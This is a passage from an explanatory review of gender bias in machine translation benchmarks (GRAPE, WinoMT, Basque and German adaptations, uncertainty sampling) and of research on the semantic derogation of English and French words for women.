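| M2M100 | 97.5% | 97% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71% |
| Google Translate | 98.5% | 96% | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | 95.5% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 96% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 89% | 93% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
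| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 79% | 83% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |

The systems treated neutral jobs almost exactly like masculine ones, which suggests a masculine default. The masculine share drops sharply in the last column, which shows stereotyping. Even there, the feminine is not the usual choice in every system, and in Greek the masculine share for those jobs ranged from 39% to 73%.

A system can have a share near 50% in the last column without treating each job evenly. Averaged over systems and languages, 374 of the 436 occupations had the same gender in more than 80% of their translations, and 293 of these never varied. Only about 30 fell between 30% and 70%. Nurses, midwives and housekeeping supervisors were consistently feminine, while miners, judges and visual artists were masculine. Changing the kind of text, such as from a news report to a conversation, usually made no difference.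 Decoding can produce this all-or-nothing pattern from a moderate preference for one gender.

Measuring the output against labour statistics instead of an equal split changed the French totals very little, because men hold about half of the jobs in the French reference. Google Translate's masculine score fell from +0.92 to +0.89. In Greek, where the reference contains more men, its score fell from +0.97 to +0.72. The mismatch is clearer in individual jobs. Most systems made administrative and specialised secretaries masculine in over 80% of the French translations, though more than 90% of these workers in France were women in 2023. The resulting masculine GRAPE score is at least +7.

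Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also report that the systems' choices correlate more strongly with stereotypes than with the workforce's actual makeup. For Claude in French, the correlation was 0.69 with the 1975 stereotype ratings and 0.63 with labour data (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The gap between the two correlations was at most 0.13, and there was none for the larger NLLB model in French. With only 59 groups of occupations to compare, this is weaker evidence for the idea than the Hungarian survey.

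The labelling also deserves some caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the gender of each translated title, and its accuracy of 98.3% in French and 99.5% in Greek was measured on texts that it had also written. Real translations contain errors that such texts may lack.

Systems that write new text may behave differently from systems that translate. *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) describes 4,050 workplace dialogues that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini wrote in French, German and Russian. Masculine forms made up 60% of the gendered words overall, although Claude leaned slightly towards the feminine. But the count includes articles and adjectives, which in these languages also agree with nouns for things. In French, for example, the "la" in "la promotion" counts as feminine whatever the employee's gender, so the 60% is a poor estimate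 of how often the models portrayed the employee as a man.

### Basque into Spanish and French

The most recent large translation test starts from Basque, which has no gendered pronouns. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into Basque, so the pronouns no longer revealed any worker's gender. After editing the translations by hand and removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,827 sentences about 78 occupations.

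Fifteen systems translated them into Spanish, and fourteen of these also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms in each language it translated into. The researchers calculated how closely the share of feminine translations for each job followed the share of women in that job, according to July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service.

| System | Correlation with Basque labour data, Spanish | Correlation, French |
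|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The correlation measures whether jobs with more women get more feminine titles, not how many titles are feminine overall. A system that used the masculine for 99% of carpenters and 90% of nurses would still follow the labour market in this sense. GPT-5 could therefore have both the highest correlation in Spanish and a masculine skew. The further training in Basque that turned Llama into Latxa nearly doubled the correlation in Spanish. That training may have taught the model more about Basque jobs or just improved its Basque.

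The jobs with the highest masculine scores are done mostly by women. The last column below gives the share of masculine titles, calculated from the average score across systems.

| Job | Women in the job, Basque Country | Masculine GRAPE, Spanish | Masculine titles this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
| receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
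| hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

Housekeepers have by far the highest score because so few of them are men, even though the systems made them masculine less often than the other three jobs. The figure for tailors also needs care because the researchers matched each job by hand to the closest official category. If the category for tailors also covers seamstresses, that could explain why nearly all the "tailors" are women.

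Nurse was the only job that several systems put mostly in the feminine. Its feminine GRAPE score was 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French, and Murillo and colleagues conclude that the overuse of the feminine was very weak. That conclusion is unsafe because scores this low are compatible with complete stereotyping. If 85% of nurses are women, a system that puts every nurse in the feminine scores only 0.18.

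High feminine scores were rare, and most came from mistranslations. One system translated "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the name of the police force, which is grammatically feminine.

The sentences follow a template, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so more reasoning might change its results. The newest models in any of these translation tests are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. All three date from 2025, so the results do not establish how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

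### Whether an adjective changes the gender

Real sentences often describe a worker as well as naming the job. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tested how such descriptions affect gender in translation, using 30 jobs and 15 adjectives in sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work." Ten jobs were among the most female-dominated in US statistics, ten were among the most male-dominated and ten were mixed. Earlier research on word associations had linked five adjectives with women and five with men, and found the rest neutral. DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B translated the sentences into Spanish, German, Greek and Dutch, and the researchers labelled the results themselves.

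In Spanish, 73.5% of the translations were masculine on average, and 80% of GPT-4o's were. The choice of jobs accounts for much of the difference between these figures and GAMBIT's, which show a stronger masculine default. A system that used the feminine for the ten female-dominated jobs and the masculine for all the others would have a masculine share of 67%, so an overall percentage is hard to interpret without the list of jobs.

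Adjectives had almost no effect on the male-dominated and mixed jobs, which were masculine in 87% to 93% of the Spanish, German and Greek translations. They had some effect on the female-dominated jobs, where "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. "Stable" seemed to have the same effect, mainly because the systems often took it to mean a building for horses. Of the female-dominated jobs, "assistant" had the smallest share of women and was more likely than most to be translated as masculine.

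Farkas and Németh had found a similarly small effect with "good" and "bad". Adding one of these adjectives, with or without "very", changed the pronoun for 5% to 12% of the jobs, nearly always from "she" to "he". The feminine share fell from 21% with no adjective to 16% with "good" and 9% with "very bad". Since both praise and criticism lowered the feminine share, part of the effect may come from the longer sentence. In both studies, the job predicted the gender much better than the adjective did.

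### What to compare the output with

The studies disagree about what an unbiased system would do. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues describe a choice between a normative standard, such as equal shares for men and women, and a predictive one, such as labour statistics. A third possible standard is that the translation should not state a gender.

A translation system might make every nurse feminine and every engineer and visual artist masculine. Assuming invented but plausible gender ratios for these jobs, how biased this output appears depends heavily on the measure used.

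| Job | Women in the job | Form the system always uses | GRAPE for that form, equal shares | GRAPE for that form, labour shares | Bias score of Farkas and Németh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 85% | feminine | +1.00 | +0.18 | 0 |
| engineer | 15% | masculine | +1.00 | +0.18 | 0 |
| visual artist | 52% | masculine | +1.00 | +1.08 | 0.08 |

All three jobs are as skewed as they can be when measured against equal shares. GRAPE with labour shares shows little bias for the nurse and the engineer but much more for the artist. The Hungarian method shows almost no bias, because it measures only whether the system chose the majority gender and how large that majority is. A system that translated every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man would therefore score well, even though it stereotyped both occupations completely.

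The argument for using masculine and feminine forms equally often is that an ambiguous source gives no reason to prefer either. The argument against is that readers may want the likeliest translation, and most nurses are women. If 85% of nurses are women and the text doesn't indicate a nurse's gender, always using the feminine will be right 85% of the time. Using it for a random 85% of nurses matches the labour market but is right only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Anyone who defends a system as reflecting society therefore has to choose whether it should make the most accurate guess about each person or reproduce the profession's gender balance.

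The actual output achieves neither in many jobs. In the Basque study, receptionists were masculine in about 93% of the Spanish translations, while 89% of real receptionists were women. Guesses in those proportions would match the person's gender about one time in six. Reading the Spanish masculine as generic, and so not as a guess, is a weak defence of the systems because the test sentences mostly describe one particular person. It also does not explain why nurses were translated as feminine.

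It is also hard to decide which country's labour statistics to use. Prates and colleagues applied US figures to sentences from twelve languages. Farkas and Németh point out that a system's training text may come from speakers of the source language or of the target language, so either country's figures could be appropriate. Their error rate was 35% with Hungarian figures and 44% with American ones, although the two sets did not cover exactly the same jobs. The choice is harder for Spanish, which is spoken in many countries, because it is rarely clear from a translation which of them the reader lives in. The way statisticians group jobs also affects the comparison. The Hungarian census puts dancers and choreographers in one category that is 58% women, while Google Translate made the dancer "she" and the choreographer "he".

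Official figures may also describe some kinds of work badly. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares survey answers about which gender people associate with a job against data on who does it. The two correlated strongly in the United States (0.95) and in formal employment in India (0.89), but not in informal work in India (−0.01). Each of these figures rests on few cases, because the study covered only 12 occupations in total. The language models it tested, which included GPT-5.1, reproduced the patterns of particular countries when asked about them, but skewed male when they generated media in local languages. The study did not test translation, but it suggests that choosing the right country's statistics would not be enough, because a model can reproduce those statistics when asked and still skew male in what it writes.

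Prates and colleagues held that a translation tool should reproduce no more inequality than already exists in society. They added that keeping the source's neutrality would be a valid aim where the target language allows it, as English does with "they". The feminine nurse, the masculine engineer and the masculine artist all fail this neutrality standard, since each translation adds a gender that the source left open. A set of translations split evenly between men and women would fail for the same reason. Applying the standard requires no labour statistics or choice of country, but it is much harder to meet in Spanish than in English.

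Hackenbuchner and colleagues applied it to 30 sentences containing "their", such as "The assistant finished their work", and treated any masculine or feminine translation as incorrect. None of the four systems produced any neutral translations in Spanish. Google Translate and DeepL sometimes wrongly treated "their" as plural, and translated a singular "firefighter" as "los bomberos" (the firefighters).

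GRAPE counts only masculine and feminine translations, so it cannot give a system credit for meeting this standard. A system that produced 90 neutral translations and ten masculine ones would get the same score as one that produced 100 masculine translations. This had little effect in the French and Greek tests, since fewer than 15% of the translations kept the gender open, but it would matter a great deal for a system designed to avoid gendered titles.

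## Feminine titles lost when the source states the gender

A Spanish translation of "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" should call the doctor "la doctora". To write that, a system in effect has to link "her" to the doctor and not the nurse, carry the feminine gender over to the doctor, and choose the feminine article and ending. People find the first step easy. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) puts human agreement on sentences like this at roughly 95%.

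A neural system doesn't perform these steps separately, but its mistakes can show where the translation went wrong. In 2019 Google Translate turned "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" into "Al conserje no le gusta el panadero porque ella siempre desordena la cocina". It kept the pronoun feminine ("ella") but gave the baker a masculine title ("el panadero"), so a Spanish reader can't tell who "ella" is. In the sentence about the doctor, "her" can become "le", which is the same for men and women, so nothing in the Spanish would reveal that a masculine title was wrong.

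Translation systems write from left to right, so a wrong title can also cause errors later in the text. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a German translation that used the masculine "den Entwickler" for a woman developer and then referred to her as "er" (he).

### WinoMT and its three measures

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT by combining two English tests of how well software links pronouns to people. Of its 3,888 sentences, about 1,820 give the worker a masculine pronoun, about the same number give a feminine one, and 240 give a neutral one. The set is balanced between roles that are stereotypical according to US labour statistics, such as a female nurse, and roles that are not, such as a male receptionist.

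The test needs no human translations. One program matches the English job title to its counterpart in the translation, and another identifies its gender from the grammar. When native speakers checked samples from every system and language, they agreed with the automatic result 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

Researchers report three numbers. Accuracy is the percentage of titles with the right gender. The second number, written ΔG, is the system's score on masculine titles minus its score on feminine ones. Each score is an F1, which combines precision P (the share of the titles a system made masculine, say, that should be masculine) with recall R (the share of the men who got a masculine title):

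F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ΔG can be much smaller than the difference in how often a system gives men and women the right title. Suppose a test has 100 men and 100 women. A system uses the masculine for 90 of the men and 60 of the women, and the feminine for everyone else. Its accuracy is 65%. The masculine F1 is 72 (60% precision, 90% recall) and the feminine F1 is 53 (80% precision, 40% recall), so ΔG is 19 points. But men got the right title 50 percentage points more often than women.

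The third number, ΔS, is performance on stereotypical roles minus performance on non-stereotypical ones. The 2019 paper describes it as a difference in F1, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, points out that the published code uses accuracy.

The neutral sentences also affect the overall score. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, TowerInstruct's overall accuracy of 58.6% is consistent with its separate scores for men and women only if all 240 neutral sentences count as errors. If they do, a system that chose the right gender for every "he" and "she" sentence would score 94%, and one that always used the masculine would score 47%.

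### The 2019 results

The first results for Spanish were poor.

| System in 2019 | Accuracy | ΔG (masculine minus feminine) | ΔS (stereotypical minus non-stereotypical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Translate | 59.4% | 15.4 | 22.3 |
| Google Translate | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Microsoft Translator | 47.3% | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| SYSTRAN | 45.6% | 46.3 | 15.0 |

Microsoft and SYSTRAN did about as well as a system that always used the masculine. SYSTRAN's large ΔG and smaller ΔS suggest that its main problem was a masculine default. Microsoft's German translations had a ΔG of zero, so men had no overall advantage, but a ΔS of 30.2 because of heavy occupational stereotyping. Using only one of these measures would have made one of the systems look better than it was.

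Stanovsky and colleagues then added "pretty" before every woman's job title and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. "The pretty baker" became "la panadera bonita", so the system could produce the feminine noun, and its original error came at an earlier step. The trick uses one stereotype to counter another, and it is useless as a remedy because whoever adds the adjective must already know which person the pronoun refers to.

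### Sentences with an unmistakable cue

Pronouns in WinoMT usually have a natural reading, but other readings are sometimes possible. When the doctor asks the nurse to help "her", for example, "her" could be a third woman. Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, argue that earlier tests contained only a handful of strictly unambiguous sentences. They wrote a small grammar that generates up to 1.8 million of them, such as "My sister is a carpenter" and "My nurse is a good father". In these sentences, the first step, linking the gender cue to the right person, is as easy as possible.

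They translated the sentences into 20 languages with three families of open models. The best result in any language was 74%, for Portuguese. In Spanish the strongest model, the larger version of M2M-100, gave 63% of the titles the right gender and 20% the wrong one. The software could not classify the other 17%, often because the translation was wrong, as when "engineer" became "ingeniería" (engineering). Leaving out the unclassified titles raises the Spanish score to about 76%.

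Accuracy was lower for women than for men. With a feminine cue, the larger M2M-100 was around 40% accurate in most languages. Accuracy also fell more for women when the job went against stereotype. In Spanish, accuracy for women was 27 percentage points lower in stereotypically male jobs than in stereotypically female ones. For men, it was 12 points lower in stereotypically female jobs than in stereotypically male ones.

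Two further experiments help narrow down the cause. Renduchintala and Williams expected a cue before the job title to help more than one after it, because the system would already have translated the cue when it reached the title, but they found no noticeable difference. They also invented job titles, such as "nurson" and "farper", that no one could have stereotyped. The model still did better when the cue was masculine, which is evidence of a masculine default, although the evidence is imperfect because "nurson" looks a lot like "nurse".

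### When the source noun already has a gender

Google Translate turned the German "die Managerin" into "el gerente", a male manager. "Managerin" can only mean a woman manager, so a system doesn't need a pronoun to work out her gender, which should make the task easier still. The example comes from Kappl's test of six systems on WinoMTDE, Kappl's German adaptation of WinoMT, which has 288 sentences with equal numbers of men and women.

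The table gives the results for translation into Spanish. The second column of figures leaves out translations in which the software could not identify a gender.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy without unidentified cases | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 99.0% | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 94.1% | 96.8% | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepL | 83.1% | 89.7% | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Amazon Translate | 72.7% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 6.8 |
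| Google Translate | 66.8% | 78.0% | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 62.0% | 72.7% | 16.8 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small general language model, translated almost all of the Spanish test correctly. SYSTRAN came close, and Kappl suggests this is because it combines statistics with hand-written grammatical rules, which can map a German feminine noun directly to a Spanish one. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 75.5% in Italian and 55.4% in Russian, or 87.4% and 66.5% without the unidentified cases, and SYSTRAN's fell to 37.0% in Russian.

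These scores can't be compared with the 2019 ones to measure progress, because the German nouns mark gender, while in the English sentences only the pronoun does. Google and Microsoft got about a quarter of the identifiable Spanish titles wrong even though the German title itself gave the gender, so difficulty in linking pronouns to people cannot fully explain the errors.

### Confidence in the wrong places

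Accuracy tests usually score one translation per sentence, which doesn't show how close the system came to choosing the other form. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) drew 128 translations of each WinoMT sentence from two families of older open models. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", OPUS-MT made the mechanic feminine in 43 of the 128 Spanish samples. The pronoun had some effect, since every sample was masculine with "he" or "they", but a system that always outputs the likelier form would still get her gender wrong.

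The researchers argue that a good system should be confident when the source gives a gender and uncertain when it does not. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when all the sampled translations are the same and rises as they vary more. They prefer a version of entropy that treats translations with similar meanings as less different. They therefore expect a good system to have higher entropy on sentences with "they" than on sentences with "he" or "she".

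| Target language and model | Correct gender with "he" or "she" | Entropy with "he" or "she" | Entropy with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, OPUS-MT | 68.0% | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Spanish, M2M100 | 70.8% | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| French, OPUS-MT | 64.3% | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| French, M2M100 | 61.7% | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian, OPUS-MT | 45.3% | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Ukrainian, M2M100 | 47.8% | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Russian, OPUS-MT | 48.6% | 1.56 | 1.68 |
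| Russian, M2M100 | 48.5% | 1.83 | 2.29 |

The Spanish and French models were more accurate when the gender was stated, but they became more certain when it was not, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. A system with a high WinoMT score may therefore still treat ambiguous sentences unevenly.

The entropy figures need some care because they also respond to changes in wording unrelated to gender. The Spanish sentence about the male mechanic had an entropy of 0.75, although every sample used "el mecánico". The counts of masculine and feminine forms are easier to interpret, and they show the same problem. After the researchers adjusted OPUS-MT to weaken the link between jobs and gender, all 128 Ukrainian samples made the mechanic feminine when the source had "she", up from 72. An accuracy test would count this as complete success. But the adjusted model had replaced one fixed assumption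 with another, because it also made the mechanic feminine in every sample when the source had "they".

### Newer language models

The newer language models err most often on women in jobs associated with men. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* reports that TowerInstruct, translating into Italian, gave women the right title 65.4% of the time in stereotypically female jobs and 40.9% in stereotypically male ones. For Llama 2, the figures were 39.5% and 9.9%. The software found no gender in 9% to 13% of the three language models' translations. The researchers counted these as errors but report that their conclusions would hold even if all of them were correct.

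Larger commercial systems still made such mistakes in 2025. On 29 September, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as "la governante" although the English used "he", and "farmer" as "il contadino" although the English used "she". Two examples don't show how common the errors were. Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024), in *MiTTenS*, had earlier found mistranslated gender in every system they tested, including general language models, even for languages with plenty of training text. In *FairTranslate* (2025), a test of four language models on English–French translation, overall quality scores were highest for masculine versions, lower for feminine ones and lowest for gender-inclusive ones.

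None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Judging by GPT-4o-mini's Spanish results, those models probably handle short, explicit sentences well in Spanish, but GPT-4o-mini's Italian and Russian results suggest they may not do so in every language.

### What challenge sets leave out

WinoMT and its successors are challenge sets, collections of sentences written to provoke a particular kind of error. People rarely write sentences like these, such as one in which a mechanic calls "someone" about a repair, so a system's error rate on them does not measure its error rate on ordinary text.

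Two comparisons with more natural sentences give different results. Rescigno and colleagues annotated all kinds of gendered words in sentences that do not follow a template. When the English identified a person as a woman and the Italian also gave that person a gender, TowerInstruct wrongly used the masculine in 8 of 112 cases (7%) and mBART in 25 of 113 (22%). TowerInstruct never wrongly used the feminine for a man, and mBART did so twice. Both models do far worse on WinoMT, getting about half of the women's titles wrong. However, many of the words in the Italian study were adjectives and pronouns, not job titles, and the sentences had not been chosen to contradict stereotypes.

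Real text selected for stereotypes is no easier to translate than artificial sentences. *The power of Prompts* (2024) reports Spanish results for one version of NLLB-200 on WinoMT and on Gold BUG, a set drawn from real English text. Accuracy was 89.3% for stereotypical roles and 58.1% for the others on WinoMT, compared with 71.5% and 48.8% on Gold BUG. The gap was smaller on Gold BUG, at 23 points instead of 31, but both scores were lower. WinoMT's artificial sentences may therefore exaggerate how often readers encounter a wrong title without creating the underlying weakness.

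Newer models may have been trained on WinoMT's sentences, which have been public since 2019. The set contains no reference translations to memorise, which limits the risk, but developers can still tune a system to its few sentence patterns. Stanovsky and colleagues warned in 2019 that the set would probably be easy to overfit, meaning that a system could do well on its sentences without improving elsewhere.

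The scoring also checks little besides gender, so a system can pass with the wrong profession or a nonexistent word, as long as the software classifies it as feminine. Renduchintala and Williams give "Mi hermana es carpenteria" as an example of a correct result, although the Spanish for a woman carpenter is "carpintera".

In some languages, a masculine title can be correct for a woman. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that in Icelandic, pronouns and adjectives that agree with a masculine noun are grammatically correct whatever the person's gender. Russian speakers often avoid an existing feminine title because it sounds derogatory. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of "vrachikha", a feminine form of "vrach" (doctor) that many consider rude. People therefore call a woman doctor "vrach" and may show her gender in the verb. OPUS-MT sometimes similarly combined a masculine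 noun for "courier" with a feminine verb. A test that checks only the noun counts this as an error.

The use of masculine-only titles may explain part of the low Russian scores. For GPT-4o-mini, Kappl suggests a different reason, that OpenAI has less data from Russian users because it doesn't allow them access. Neither explanation is likely to account for all the low scores, because OPUS-MT and M2M100 did just as badly in Ukrainian, for which Staliūnaitė and colleagues list no such titles.

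Like the Spanish women who call themselves "médico", some French-speaking women prefer the masculine title. Renduchintala and Williams cite research in which these French speakers said the masculine sounded more prestigious. Their benchmark still requires the feminine for every woman, because an automatic test needs one fixed answer per sentence.

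## Semantic derogation in human language

Women who choose a masculine title because it sounds more prestigious are also judging the feminine one to be less prestigious. In her 1975 essay "The Semantic Derogation of Woman", the linguist Muriel Schulz argued that English words for women have a long history of losing standing in this way. The term "semantic derogation" comes from that essay.

In *Language and woman's place* (1973), Lakoff compared "master" with "mistress". "Master" still means someone with authority or skill, whereas "mistress", which once meant a woman in charge of a household, now usually means a woman having an affair. Lakoff argued that nobody could predict such differences without knowing the roles that society gives to men and women, and that society treats women's roles as dependent on men's. The evidence came mainly from Lakoff's own intuitions and the speech of acquaintances,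 which Lakoff defended as a starting point for research. This evidence shows that a careful speaker hears a difference in certain pairs, but it does not show how many pairs differ or how the difference arose.

### Schulz's argument

Schulz's case runs roughly as follows:

1. A language reflects the attitudes of the people who use it. Someone who says "terrorist" where another person would say "freedom fighter" reveals a prejudice.
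2. English words for women have repeatedly changed for the worse.
3. The matching words for men have mostly escaped.
4. Several things can make a word's meaning worse, but prejudice against women best explains this pattern.

A large collection of words provides evidence that English terms for women have acquired negative senses more often than terms for men. hellog〜英語史ブログ (2014), a Japanese blog on the history of English, summarizes many of them. "Mother", "sister", "aunt" and "niece" all had disreputable senses at some time, while "father", "brother", "uncle" and "nephew" did not. Among words for occupations and roles, "abbess" and "needlewoman" came to be associated with prostitution, but "footman", "yeoman" and "squire" remained respectable. Schulz acknowledged that some words for men are mildly insulting, such as "geezer" and "codger" for old men.

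To explain semantic derogation, Schulz used a list of causes by the linguist Stephen Ullmann, which *Revered and reviled* (Levshina, Koptjevskaja-Tamm and Östling, 2024) summarizes. One cause is association. If men tend to think of women in sexual terms, any word for a woman can pick up a sexual connotation. Another is euphemism, as when speakers use a polite word for a prostitute until the word is no longer polite. Schulz found evidence of both but gave most weight to prejudice, which combines a low opinion of women with sweeping generalization. She concluded that the changes in meaning reflect contempt for women and help sustain it.

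Schulz went further and traced the prejudice to men's fear of women, which she considered basically sexual, as hellog〜英語史ブログ explains in another post. No study of vocabulary could confirm that, and the rest of the argument doesn't need it. The more serious weakness is in the collection of words. Examples of words for women that have taken on worse meanings are easy to find, but they don't show how many other words for women have not, or how many words for men have.

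### Telling derogation from its neighbours

Pejoration is any change in a word's meaning for the worse, whatever the word refers to. "Knave", from the Old English "cnafa" ("boy"), came to mean a dishonest man. Words for men can therefore undergo pejoration too, which is consistent with Schulz's claim that most of them escape it. Levshina and colleagues cite earlier work that found far more improvements in meaning among words for men than among words for women. "Page", for instance, once meant any boy and came to mean the young attendant of a person of rank. In French, "garçon" still means "boy", but "garce", which once meant "girl", now means "bitch".

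Phrases such as "lady doctor" mark a woman as an exception in her job and can be condescending. They are not semantic derogation, because "doctor" keeps its usual meaning and no feminine word has taken on a new one.

An epicene noun, which has the same form for men and women, can also become derogatory when it refers to a woman. One of Lakoff's examples is "professional". Levshina and colleagues note that the word is a compliment to a man, but that calling a woman a professional in English, French or Japanese can be a euphemism for calling her a prostitute.

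Derogation is hardest to identify when men and women did different jobs. "Governor" and "governess" are the standard example of an unequal pair, but an 1874 word list reproduced by Victorian Voices pairs "governess" with "tutor". By then a governess was a woman who taught children in a private household, and a man who did the same work was a tutor. Comparing "governess" with "governor", the head of a colony or state, therefore exaggerates the difference. However, "governess" had earlier meant a woman who governed, and it lost that sense while "governor" kept it. A woman who runs an American state today is called its governor. The pair is a case of derogation, though part of the difference in meaning reflects the work that women were allowed to do.

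A pair of words can also become unequal without derogation. "Couturier" (fashion designer) and "couturière" (seamstress) both come from "couture", meaning sewing. The masculine word may have risen from sewing to design while the feminine one kept its meaning. Only the history of both words can show which of them changed, so a list of unequal modern pairs is weak evidence for Schulz's claim.

### Two centuries of English and French

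A fairer test is to choose the word pairs in advance and track all of them. *A computational evaluation of gender asymmetry in semantic change* (Schnell and Xu, 2021) did this for English and French. Its English pairs came from earlier research on gender in language software, so the words were not selected for having worsened in meaning.

They scored each word by the company it keeps in digitized books. The score uses positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

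PPMI(w, c) = max(0, log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))])

If "actress" occurs near "good" twice as often as chance predicts, their PPMI is log 2. If it occurs there less often than chance predicts, their PPMI is zero. Schnell and Xu added up each word's PPMI with a long list of positive words and subtracted its PPMI with a list of negative ones:

sentiment(w) = Σ PPMI(w, positive words) − Σ PPMI(w, negative words)

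They then measured how much each word's sentiment changed between the first decade of the 1800s and the 1990s, or over the part of that period with enough examples.

| Words | Pairs | Average change, masculine | Average change, feminine | Pairs in which the masculine word fared better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English nouns | 100 | +2.61 | −0.50 | 62 |
| French nouns | 100 | +0.78 | +0.77 | 48 |
| French adjectives | 191 | +0.19 | −0.22 | 100 |
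| French occupational nouns | 25 | +1.35 | +0.06 | not reported |

In English, the masculine word fared better in 62 of 100 pairs. If neither gender had an advantage, a split at least this favourable to the masculine would occur about once in 95 attempts. This supports Schulz's view that the two words in a pair develop differently. It lends weaker support to the view that women's words get worse, because the feminine words fell only slightly on average and most of the gap comes from masculine words that improved.

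Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average, could also explain part of the English result, but it does not account for the difference between the sexes. The feminine word started with the higher sentiment in 60 of the 100 pairs, so it had further to fall. In those pairs, the feminine words fell by 2.38 on average and the masculine words rose by 3.45. In the other 40 pairs, where the masculine word started higher, regression alone should have produced the reverse, but both words rose, the feminine by 2.32 and the masculine by 1.35.

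In French, the masculine and feminine nouns changed by almost exactly the same amount. When one word in a pair started higher, the two tended to converge, as regression to the mean predicts. Schnell and Xu suggest that French, as a language with grammatical gender, may have had its biases built in long before 1800, while English was still acquiring words such as "policewoman". This explanation is a guess, since they compared only two languages.

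The French result for occupations is inconclusive. The difference between masculine and feminine job titles was not statistically significant, but 25 pairs are too few to distinguish an effect of the size found in English from no effect. The gap was about 0.29 standard deviations, practically the same as the gap of 0.30 across all the English pairs. Schnell and Xu describe the feminine job titles as declining, but the average change for these titles was slightly positive. As in English, most of the change was in the masculine titles.

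The English figure is also weak evidence about job titles in particular. The list includes "son" and "daughter" and "bull" and "cow" alongside "actor" and "actress", and Schnell and Xu did not analyse the English occupations separately.

### Attitudes towards women in recent texts

Levshina and colleagues tested the cause that Schulz considered most important, which is that words for women worsen because people think badly of women. If so, writers should express more negative attitudes when they mention a woman than when they mention a man. The researchers collected about 250,000 sentences containing a word from one of seven pairs, such as "woman" and "man", "wife" and "husband", and "mother-in-law" and "father-in-law". The English and Russian sentences came from fiction published between 1950 and 2019, and the Chinese ones from news reports published between 1991 and 2010.

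Two programs labelled the attitude towards the person in each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. One was PyABSA, which was trained mostly on reviews of products and restaurants. The other was the language model GPT-3.5, which labelled a sample of about 26,000 sentences.

Neither program found consistently more negative attitudes towards women in any of the three languages. In English, the odds of PyABSA giving a positive label rather than a negative one were about 7% higher for women, while GPT-3.5 found no difference. The only result in line with Schulz's account was in Russian, where PyABSA gave men slightly more positive labels in the singular and in sentences by women writers.

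The programs' labels did provide some evidence that writers describe men more neutrally. In Chinese, the odds of a neutral label from PyABSA were 1.6 times as high for men as for women. GPT-3.5's labels showed a smaller difference in Russian and no consistent one in English or Chinese. Levshina and colleagues connect this with ambivalent sexism, the psychological theory that hostility towards women coexists with a fond but restrictive view of them. Women would then attract both more praise and more criticism, which could cancel out in an average.

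The automatic labels were not very accurate. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' hand labels 67% to 72% of the time. PyABSA's matched 59% of the time in English, 42% in Chinese and only 26.5% in Russian. That last figure is worse than random guessing, so PyABSA's Russian results deserve little weight.

Even with perfect labels, the study could test little of Schulz's account of the past, because its sentences are too recent. The attitudes of novelists since 1950 reveal little about those of the people who turned "hussy", originally a form of "housewife", into an insult centuries earlier. The study also measured what writers say about people more than what the words themselves contribute. When the researchers swapped the genders in a sample of sentences, for example by replacing "woman" with "man", PyABSA gave the same label 87% to 89% of the time.

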